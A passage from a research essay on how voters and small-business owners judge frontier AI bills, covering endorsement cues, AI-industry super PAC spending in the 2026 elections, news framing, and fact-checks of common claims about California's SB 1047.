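| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 49.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 |

The shortcut still worked, but less well. The average gap across the five initiatives rose from about 1 point to 6 for voters with the cue and stayed at about 26 or 27 for voters without it. With so few voters in each group, chance could move any of these gaps by ten points or more, so the near-perfect matches in the original results were probably partly due to luck.

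The rescoring also covered a group Lupia had left out, voters who knew what the initiatives would do but not where the insurers stood. Their votes differed from those of fully informed voters by 16 points on average. Knowing the insurers' position thus brought people closer to the fully informed vote than knowing what the initiatives would do. But fully informed voters also knew the insurers' position, so if everyone who learned it simply voted against the insurers, the groups who knew it would have voted alike whether or not that was the right choice for them. Lupia also did not assign the knowledge at random, so people who knew the insurers' position may also have followed the campaign more closely.

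### When an endorsement tells voters something

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later set out two conditions that make an endorsement useful: the speaker is knowledgeable and shares the voter's interests. The speaker must actually meet these conditions, because a voter who merely believes that the speaker does may be persuaded without learning anything true. When their interests differ, a penalty for lying can keep the speaker honest, as can a good chance that somebody will check the claim or a visible sacrifice that the speaker would make only if the matter were important.

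The insurers did not share drivers' interest in lower premiums, but their position still helped voters. The insurers understood the initiatives and everybody could guess what they wanted, so a driver could vote the other way. Voters can learn as much from a company that opposes their interests as from one that shares them, as long as they know which it is.

Suppose a voter thinks a frontier AI bill is equally likely to be good or bad for people like her, and an AI laboratory then endorses it. She believes that the laboratory would endorse 30% of good bills and only 5% of bad ones, since complying costs it money. The chance that this bill is good rises to

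0.5 × 0.30 ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 86%.

How much she learns from the endorsement depends on what she thinks the laboratory's motives are. Suppose she suspects that it likes rules that hurt its smaller rivals, and would therefore endorse 25% of bad bills too. The same calculation then gives a 55% chance that the bill is good, barely above the 50% she started with.

### AI companies on both sides

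AI companies have taken different positions on these bills. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version and later endorsed other California legislation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). By 2026 the split had spread to elections, where two networks of super PACs were competing. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support.

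Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules. Election filings show that it has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic. Because industry money is on both sides, someone who distrusts the AI industry in 2026 can't simply do the opposite of what the industry wants, as a driver in 1988 could with the insurers.

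Many people distrust the regulations that AI companies propose for their own industry. In a June 2026 poll reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the companies' proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% didn't have enough information to say. Among people who took a view, nearly two-thirds considered the proposals mainly self-serving.

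That result suggests that a company's endorsement could reduce support for a bill, but respondents were judging industry proposals in general, and Verasight did not measure whether their support for any bill changed. The effect would probably be small if people know little about the company. In the same survey, when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic in March.

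Politicians have already attacked rivals for having AI company support. In a debate before the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Micah Lasher accused Alex Bores of hiding half the story by complaining about the AI company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic "spending a million dollars to elect him" (Fortune, 2026). A voter who accepted this would have seen Anthropic's money as a sign that it expected favours. Bores's allies could answer that the company was supporting rules that would bind it too. Both readings fit what voters could observe. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, thinks the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

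Voters often can't tell that an AI company is involved. Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees, chiefly Think Big, which aims at Democratic voters, and American Mission, which aims at Republicans. Public First's affiliates include Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Someone who sees one of those names at the end of an advertisement has no reason to think of AI. The money is also hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election work. The nonprofit that received them has nevertheless given about $24 million to three super PACs. It does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check whose money it passed on.

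Large companies fund other groups that claim to speak for ordinary people or small companies. Build American AI, a policy organisation that Leading the Future funds, promotes a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the organisation had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar a name. Names collected this way are weak evidence of a movement, though the people on the list may well agree with the organisation. In earlier fights over technology law, Google and Amazon funded the Connected Commerce Council, which claimed to be a voice for small online businesses. A shop owner who followed such a group would unknowingly be taking advice from companies whose interests might differ from hers.

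### What a pope, a senator and an investor said about AI

Voters might also listen to prominent people outside the AI companies. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the results of an Institute for Family Studies survey that asked almost 6,200 Americans about statements by five public figures. Pope Leo XIV's statement, which asked people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment" and to develop systems that reflect justice, got the most agreement, at 60% of voters. 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, who accused AI of working against "the working man" and installing a rich elite.

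The statements in favour of AI were less popular. Voters agreed by 38% to 18% with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described the benefits of faster scientific progress. They agreed by 35% to 21% with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who wanted to remove red tape. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation; 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

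The survey found a 28-point difference in agreement between the Pope's statement on AI and Andreessen's, but this does not show that voters trust the Pope on AI more than they trust investors. The institute removed the names before showing people the statements, so respondents were reacting only to the words unless they recognised a quotation. Including the names would not have solved the problem, because each speaker had said something different and nobody could have told whether the speaker or the statement produced the difference.

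The wording may explain most of the difference in responses to the Pope's and Andreessen's statements. Few people object to moral discernment, and someone can want AI developers to have more of it without wanting a law. Agreeing with Andreessen meant accepting both a sweeping historical claim and a moral duty. To find out whether the Pope is a better messenger, pollsters would have to split a sample randomly into thirds and show each group the same sentence, attributed to the Pope, to Andreessen or to nobody. Verasight's experiment with Bernie Sanders's name used this method, but it tested only a politician.

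### How news stories frame a bill

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that draws attention to some considerations and away from others. It doesn't have to include anything false. In an experiment by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, published in 2004, 85% of people said they would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. The opening words changed how much weight people gave to each consideration.

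A reporter can likewise describe the RAISE Act as a safety law for the largest AI laboratories or as one more state rule that companies must follow. A reader who sees only the first description may like the law better than a reader who sees only the second, even if neither believes anything false about it.

Most news about a disputed bill includes more than one frame. When Sniderman and Theriault presented both sides of an issue, people tended to take the position that fitted their existing values. In 2007 Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when a strong argument competed with a weak one, the strong one usually had more influence on people's opinions, even if they had read the weak one more often. This suggests that the side with the most money may not prevail through repetition alone, though people don't judge an argument's strength only by its accuracy.

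It is less clear that presenting both sides helps people agree about a technology they barely know. In an experiment published in 2009, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and four colleagues tested this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. They surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some read two short paragraphs, one on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks, while others did not.

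The researchers estimated that, among people who did not read the paragraphs, 61% of those who valued free markets and traditional authority expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, as did 61% of those who valued equality and collective responsibility. Among people who read the paragraphs, the estimates were 86% for the first group and 23% for the second. The average view of the whole sample barely changed, so an ordinary poll would not have shown the effect of the information.

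A 2011 study by Druckman and Toby Bolsen on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes supports the same conclusion. Adding facts to an argument did little to make it more persuasive, and people who had already formed an opinion interpreted new facts to suit it.

Balanced coverage may not divide the public, which currently agrees on AI bills, the way it divided participants in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. Americans already know far more about AI than those participants knew about nanotechnology. They have also heard plenty about AI's risks and benefits, and in summer 2026 Democrats and Republicans still gave nearly identical answers about letting the government block a dangerous model. Kahan's groups also differed in values rather than party. The experiment is a better guide to how coverage of the MONITOR Act could divide the many voters who know AI well but have never heard of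 the bill.

News stories often leave out details that would help a small-business owner judge a bill. An NPR report carried by WYSU described the RAISE Act as requiring "AI companies" to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Wright wrote in a CNN story, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, that the law would make AI companies draw up safety protocols. Neither story mentioned that the law applied only to developers of the largest models, so the owner of a twelve-person software company that uses AI could reasonably wonder whether it covered her business.

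Wright also wrote that the law would take effect in March 2026. That was the date in the text the governor had signed, but the amended act takes effect in January 2027, so even a careful reader of the story would have come away with outdated information.

Some of the coverage was mostly about the companies' rivalry. The Associated Press headlined one story *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), and Rogelberg's headline described the same race as a proxy war. Communication researchers call this a strategy frame because it presents politics as a contest and focuses on who is winning. In their 1997 book *Spiral of Cynicism*, Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson reported experiments in which such stories made people more cynical about politics. Readers of these stories learned which company was on which side, which is a kind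 of cue, but less about what the RAISE Act would require of a developer. These few articles are a fair sign of what an interested New Yorker would have found, but they can't show what most voters read.

### The advertising against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and used to work for the data company Palantir. The race, in a central Manhattan district, became the most expensive fight so far over an AI bill's sponsor, but voters heard little about the bill.

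#### What the advertisements said

The attacks began with AI policy. Late in 2025, Think Big ran an advertisement warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". States were passing their own AI laws, so the description of a chaotic patchwork was partly right, but amendments to the RAISE Act soon made the patchwork less chaotic. The claim that these rules would crush innovation is a forecast.

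In January, Think Big changed the subject and attacked Bores for Palantir's work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The narrator said "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". Bores's campaign called the group's statements false and defamatory and sent a letter demanding that it stop making them. Bores said he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had left the company because of it. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* confirmed that his time there overlapped with the contract, and noted that the controversy had begun well before he left. Think Big's sister committee had received money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

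According to City & State, the group had spent almost $120,000 on its first advertisement, which dealt with AI law, and recorded $326,000 for the second. The first therefore received only about a quarter of the money spent on the two. Later spending was much larger, and the proportion may have changed, but Think Big kept using the ICE attack. After its spending against Bores had passed $1.5 million, NBC News quoted a new digital advertisement in which the narrator claimed that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE".

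Bores's defenders also campaigned on issues other than the act. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First affiliate, told voters that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat". Both sides were trying to link their opponent to Donald Trump's supporters. That may have been sensible in a heavily Democratic district, but a voter could have watched both sides' advertisements without learning that the RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents.

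The two networks did much the same elsewhere. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Utah praising a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and one in Texas calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Any votes that such advertisements changed would not be evidence of what people think about AI regulation.

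#### What each side spent

Published totals for the Manhattan race differ because they cover different dates and kinds of spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) counts only advertising, while totals from election filings can include mailings and text messages. The Associated Press figures in the table come from Brown and colleagues.

| Source and date | Against Bores | For Bores | For Lasher |
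|---|---|---|---|
| Wesleyan Media Project, advertising to 14 June | $2.7 million | $4.3 million | $7 million |
| Brown and colleagues, published 17 June | More than $7 million | More than $10 million | Not given |
| Rogelberg, published after the vote | $8 million | $19 million | $10 million from Michael Bloomberg |

By any of these counts, the groups supporting Bores spent more than the groups attacking him, and by the end they had spent over twice as much. On advertising alone, the group backing Lasher had spent about as much by mid-June as the AI-linked groups on both sides combined. Sledge calculated that the two super PAC networks put $21.3 million into the race, which was 42% of their spending on congressional primaries.

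#### Why the result shows little about persuasion

Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Bores's loss is weak evidence that Leading the Future's advertisements against him worked. Voters who disliked AI regulation had little to gain by choosing Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same policies in Congress. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had also worked for Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, and was expected to win.

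The opposite claim, that the attacks raised Bores's support from single digits, is just as hard to test. Between the first attack and the vote, his supporters spent $19 million, journalists made him nationally known, and a crowded field narrowed to a few serious candidates. Any of these could have raised his share of the vote. Nobody knows how he would have done without the attacks, because there was only one race and all its voters could see the same campaign.

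Experiments on advertising suggest that the true effect was probably small in either direction. In 2020 the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 randomised experiments on 49 political advertisements, with about 34,000 participants. On average, seeing an advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale and their voting intention by less than one percentage point. Most of the advertisements concerned a presidential race, in which voters already knew the candidates. Advertising could matter more in a primary between lesser-known Democrats, where voters can't choose by party. But even an effect several times as large would be hard to separate from the other influences on the Manhattan race that spring.

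AI may also have mattered little to voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. Local reporters expected the Manhattan primary to depend mainly on how the candidates would fight Trump.

The November elections also do not show clearly how industry funding affected votes. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost too. But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans would have lost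 whoever paid for their advertisements. The nickname also referred to data centres, which voters can oppose because of electricity bills without having any view on catastrophic risk.

A high success rate would have been no more informative, because super PACs often support incumbents and candidates in safe seats. If a group backs twenty candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, it can expect nineteen victories even if its money changes nothing. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, so most of their wins and losses are very weak evidence of whether voters responded.

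Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect of a candidate's position on AI more directly. They told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions, chosen at random, and asked whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support by wanting AI companies to be liable for harm to children. Republican voters nationally were roughly neutral about a candidate who would limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana reacted strongly against such a candidate. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a single election. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as the researchers acknowledge, and in a real campaign they would have many other things to consider.

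The groups may have cared more about influencing other politicians than Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's agreement could expect an expensive campaign against them. By contrast, Public First wanted to assure candidates that they could take up AI policy without fear of being destroyed, its co-founder Brad Carson said, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

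It is too early to know which message legislators heard. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his race for the state Senate in June after making a point of criticising super PAC money. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. But he is only one politician, and he chose to fight. Polls and election results would not show whether other legislators had decided against writing a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign.

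## Which false beliefs about the bills are common

Lobbyists and commentators can repeat a false claim about a bill for months without many voters believing it. Voters can also misunderstand a bill on their own, for instance by guessing what it does from its name. There is good evidence about which false claims have circulated, but very little about how many people believe them.

### Eight claims checked against the bills

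Most of the documented false claims concern SB 1047, which legislators rewrote several times between February and August 2024. Some critics described provisions that legislators had already removed, and at least one supporter wrongly attributed later wording to the early drafts. The table compares three versions, using the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) for March, the California Legislature's text for June, and Brookings' account of the final bill.

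| Provision | 20 March 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, or likely to perform as well as such a model | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Much the same, plus fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million |
| Standard of safety | To escape the main duties, a developer must "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than certainty | Reasonable care |
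| Lying in a safety certificate | Perjury, a crime | Perjury | Civil liability only |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required for copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator | Required for models the developer controls |

#### "The bill covers small startups"

The belief that SB 1047 would apply to startups may be the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill, according to Brookings. The California Chamber's pollster presented it to voters as fact in August 2024. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every possible use of their models. By then, the bill's cost thresholds excluded almost every startup.

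This belief was closer to the truth in March, when the bill had no cost test. That draft could have covered a startup that found a cheap way to match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The June text removed the clause about similar performance, added the $100 million cost test, and excluded companies that build applications on other developers' models.

In August, Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cited an estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. But 3 × 10²⁵ was the threshold for fine-tuning. The three models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, had reached it through their original training, for which the threshold was 10²⁶. The firm also cited the falling cost of computing, but that would have helped startups by letting them do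 more training before they reached the $100 million threshold. Its argument about fine-tuning was better, because the clause it quoted set no minimum cost. The final bill added a $10 million minimum.

Opponents also disagreed about why startups would suffer. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill burdened original models, which it associated with startups, and spared modified ones, which it said large companies favoured. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill covered modified models, which startups rely on. The two were probably describing different drafts, but a founder who read both would have concluded that startups had no way to avoid the bill.

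Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that businesses built on a covered model could lose access to it if a court ordered a shutdown. This risk was real, but it was not a duty the bill placed on those businesses.

#### "Developers could go to jail for ordinary errors"

Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse was based on a real provision. Under the March draft, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. Chamber of Progress noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, startup founder Chris Lengerich said that developers could not account for such capabilities before training began.

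But as Wiener replied, only a knowing lie is perjury. The March draft also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

Chamber of Progress reprinted an example from Dean Ball, who later helped write the joint poll on the bill. In it, a hacker asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email, then uses the email to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball warned that the developer "might be investigated for perjury". To convict the developer, a prosecutor would have had to show that it lied in its certificate, not just that the hacker committed a crime.

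Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the objection, arguing that executives would have had to swear to judgments about the size and likelihood of remote dangers, and that a prosecutor might later have disputed whether they believed what they swore. The firm expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable risk, which would have made the certificates less informative. Brookings notes that perjury prosecutions are rare, but a founder could understand the provision and still reasonably dislike it.

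The claim that developers could go to jail for ordinary errors under SB 1047 was false of every version of the bill. Until the August amendments, developers who lied could have gone to jail. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, states that the amended bill "no longer includes any criminal violations".

#### "The bill guarantees that AI models are safe"

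This mistake would tend to raise support for a bill among people who want safe AI, yet opponents of SB 1047 did much to spread it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz told people developers would have to "prove" much the same thing.

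No version of the bill required a guarantee of safety. In the March and June versions, a developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities could still train and release a model if it took precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. The June text specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The final version required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. A company can meet that standard and still release a model that causes a disaster.

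Lovely erred in the other direction by writing that the bill had "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. Until June, developers who wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities, which sounds stricter. The critics were wrong to call that a guarantee, but they had more reason to worry in April than Lovely suggests.

#### "The bill bans open models"

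The bill never included an outright ban on open models. The claim that it did came mostly from the shutdown requirement, because a developer can't switch off copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Senator Wiener said in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (1 July 2024) that the requirement had never been meant to cover those copies.

The requirement's wording was less clear than its intention. The text of 5 June limited it to copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. An amendment on 20 June applied it both to altered copies "controlled by a developer" and to "a covered model", without specifying that the developer had to control the covered model. Li's article, which argued that the requirement would kill open-source AI, came out after this amendment. Brookings calls that claim "more ambiguous" than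 the others for this reason. The claim about downloaded copies was still arguable in July, but it was false by September because the final amendments had removed the ambiguity.

Critics were also right that early drafts left developers responsible for what other people did to their models. According to Brookings, the 16 May version let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The June text ended the original developer's responsibility once the new training exceeded 25% of the computing power used for the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that would be 5 × 10²⁵, far more than a typical user would need. Removing a model's safeguards takes much less computing power, and Brookings reports that people could do it to the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

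A jury might therefore have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless. Fear of such a verdict could have discouraged releases and deprived small firms of the open-source tools that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to protect. Brookings disputes this forecast, replying that existing negligence law might already punish careless releases, in which case SB 1047 would have changed little.

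#### "Companies need a licence before they release a model"

The California Chamber's poll described a new state agency in a way that hinted developers would need permission or a licence to train or release a model. Wiener explicitly denied this in his July letter. SB 1047 would have let developers decide whether to train or release a model, although it barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and a court could have ordered a company to fix a dangerous model before distributing it further.

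The state laws that followed don't require licences either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The MONITOR Act, however, would require federal approval before release, so a voter who assumes an AI safety bill requires licences is wrong about SB 53 but right about the MONITOR Act. A power to block particular models differs from licensing because a government could use it without making every developer apply for permission. The Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) includes such a power.

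Opponents warn of licensing, but many voters may favor it. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported a package of safety requirements that included approval by a government board before release. Some people may therefore support SB 53 because they wrongly think it requires such approval.

#### "The bill would stop deepfakes, job losses or harm to children"

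Voters could easily infer from a phrase such as "AI safety" that a bill covers problems like privacy and fraud, though supporters seldom claim this outright. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 1047 as protection against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the development of weapons of mass destruction, and automated crime. Californians in the Carnegie survey worried more about privacy and fraud than about weapons, so some of them may have supported the bill expecting it to address problems it didn't cover.

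Lawmakers have mostly handled those problems in other bills. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed bills on the use of AI in elections and in the entertainment industry. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a federal bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some about chatbots.

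Jobs are a partial exception. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have made companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft therefore dealt with job losses, but it was a mistake to believe that it would stop them, because disclosure could help officials respond to layoffs but would not prevent them.

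#### "Every state AI bill adds to the burden on model developers"

Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of state AI bills. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, reports in *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It* that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and another 1,200 in the first three months of 2026. Readers could get the impression that all of these bills regulate model developers, which the institute does not claim, when the same "patchwork" argument appears in a debate about frontier AI bills. The venture capital industry's association, NVCA, used the argument in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), and the Cato Institute's Juan Londono used it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), about a federal proposal.

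Most of the burdensome laws and bills that the Cicero Institute describes apply to businesses that use AI. Colorado's law covers companies that deploy "high-risk" systems, and an Illinois law requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. The institute also praises an Arizona bill to create AI courses for small businesses and an Oklahoma bill on computer science in high schools. Bills like these would presumably count as AI-related, though they put no duties on developers. Such categories can be broad enough that Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) has a section for bills about using AI in weather forecasting.

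An introduced bill may never become law, and only a few states have passed frontier AI laws, so the claim is false as a description of what developers face. The Cicero Institute's own argument is stronger, because a small firm that uses AI to screen job applicants may well have to follow several state laws, though not SB 53.

#### "A federal standard that replaces state law will contain safety rules"

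Despite its name, a "national standard" may not include any rules, because Congress can override state laws without replacing them. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have done that. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, objected that it stopped states from regulating AI "without putting any federal protections in place". A voter who supported the moratorium thinking it would create federal safety rules was mistaken.

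Later proposals combined preemption with safety requirements. Besides its three-year override, the Great American AI Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reported. The Senate draft of September 2026 paired preemption with a duty of care for AI companies. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

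Opponents of preemption have also exaggerated. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, said that the June draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer-protection laws "for nothing in return". The draft did offer safety frameworks in return, whether or not they were enough. It is harder to tell which state laws the draft would have displaced. The Future of Privacy Forum says the preemption clause focuses on laws that specifically regulate model development, while the Tech Oversight Project argued that many consumer protections would fall into that category.

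### How many people believe these claims

The evidence on which false beliefs are common is indirect, because no published survey seems to have tested voters or business owners on the contents of a frontier AI bill. The share of the public that thinks SB 53 covers small startups is therefore unknown, as is whether that mistake is more common than thinking the bill bans deepfakes.

Some polls measure how people react to arguments that include disputed claims. AIPI's July 2024 poll included the opponents' claim about small developers but did not ask whether respondents believed it. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested arguments against regulating AI programs that make important decisions. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found these arguments convincing, yet 79% then favoured requiring such programs to pass a government test. The arguments included a forecast that excessive caution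 would hurt innovation, which a person can find convincing without getting any fact wrong.

Surveys from other countries suggest that most people have no beliefs about specific AI laws. In KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025), 6% of New Zealanders said they were aware of AI regulations and policies in their country, although 81% thought regulation was necessary. Melbourne Business School found that 90% of Australians were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI. The Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their government's AI Safety Institute.

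People who have never heard of a law can't already have a false belief about its contents. If awareness of SB 53 among Americans were as low as awareness of AI laws in the New Zealand and Australian surveys, at most about one in ten could have misunderstood it before a pollster brought it up. Awareness is probably higher in the United States, which has more AI laws and more news about them. Neither New Zealand nor Australia had a general AI law at the time of the surveys, so some people who said they knew of none were right. People who hadn't heard of a law can still misunderstand it once a pollster mentions it, because they may assume that an "AI safety" law deals with whatever worries them about AI.

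#### What newcomers made of two AI bills

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how people interpret AI legislation, describes a system that answers questions about government documents and cites the relevant passages. The researchers tested it on 24 volunteers aged 18 to 24, most of whom used AI often but knew almost nothing about the two bills in the study. One was a New York law on automated hiring tools in public bodies and the other was a North Carolina bill on chatbots that handle health information, so neither is a frontier AI bill.

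In the main version of the study, participants read a bill for three minutes, then questioned the AI system about it for nine minutes. The researchers then hid the system and asked them to explain aloud what the bill was about, name two important provisions, say who it might affect and how opinions might differ, and suggest what to change or clarify. Each participant did this for both bills.

When participants suggested changes, most asked how the bill would work in practice, and few objected on ideological grounds. One wondered how North Carolina would license chatbots. Another asked what "AI" meant in the New York law: "Is that machine learning? Is that ChatGPT?" A third asked which industries and employees the hiring law covered.

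The last question shows that someone can spend twelve minutes with a bill and still be unsure whom it applies to. But the study's instructions may have caused some of the confusion. They asked participants to imagine helping people who were applying for jobs in New York City, which could suggest that the law covered all employers, when it concerned public bodies. The AI system also suggested questions, and one participant's concern about what happened to data after 60 days came from one of these suggestions.

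Gaikwad and colleagues sorted the answers by theme instead of marking them right or wrong, so their study doesn't show how often people misunderstood the bills. It provides some evidence that newcomers who read a bill are more often uncertain than firmly mistaken. Voters who hear about SB 53 from an advertisement might be firmly mistaken more often, since they get a claim about the bill without its text.

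Participants also trusted the system's answers largely because the answers included citations, but they rarely opened them. One participant said the citations were a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", then admitted to checking none. A chatbot that described a bill wrongly could therefore leave people feeling that they had verified a false belief. The study did not test this directly, because the system removed statements that it could not support with the documents.

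### How to measure a misperception

To find out how many people hold a false belief about SB 53, a pollster would have to ask whether statements about its provisions are true, not whether people like the law. The statements should describe what the law requires on the date of the survey, not make predictions. Some should be true, so that a respondent who rejects every statement doesn't look well informed.

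| Statement about SB 53 | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful AI models must report serious safety incidents to the state | True | Knowledge of a main duty |
| Every business that uses a chatbot must file a safety report | False | A mistake likely to lower support |
| Companies need the state's approval before they release a new model | False | A mistake that could raise or lower support |
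| The law bans the creation of deepfakes | False | A mistake likely to raise support |
| Developers must leave a copy of each model with the state library | False | Guessing, since the provision is invented |

If many people accept the invented provision, many of those who accept the other false statements are probably guessing or agreeing with whatever they read.

Respondents also need an easy way to admit that they don't know. Lundgren and Tallberg included a short quiz about AI in their seven-country survey. They told people that many others did not know the answers and offered "I don't know" on every question. Their introduction would be a good one to copy, but a pollster looking for misperceptions would need different wrong answers. One question asked which company was known for developing AI and listed Anthropic alongside a shipping line, a mining company and an insurer. Wrong options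 like these identify people who don't know much about AI, but finding misperceptions requires wrong options that people have heard and might believe.

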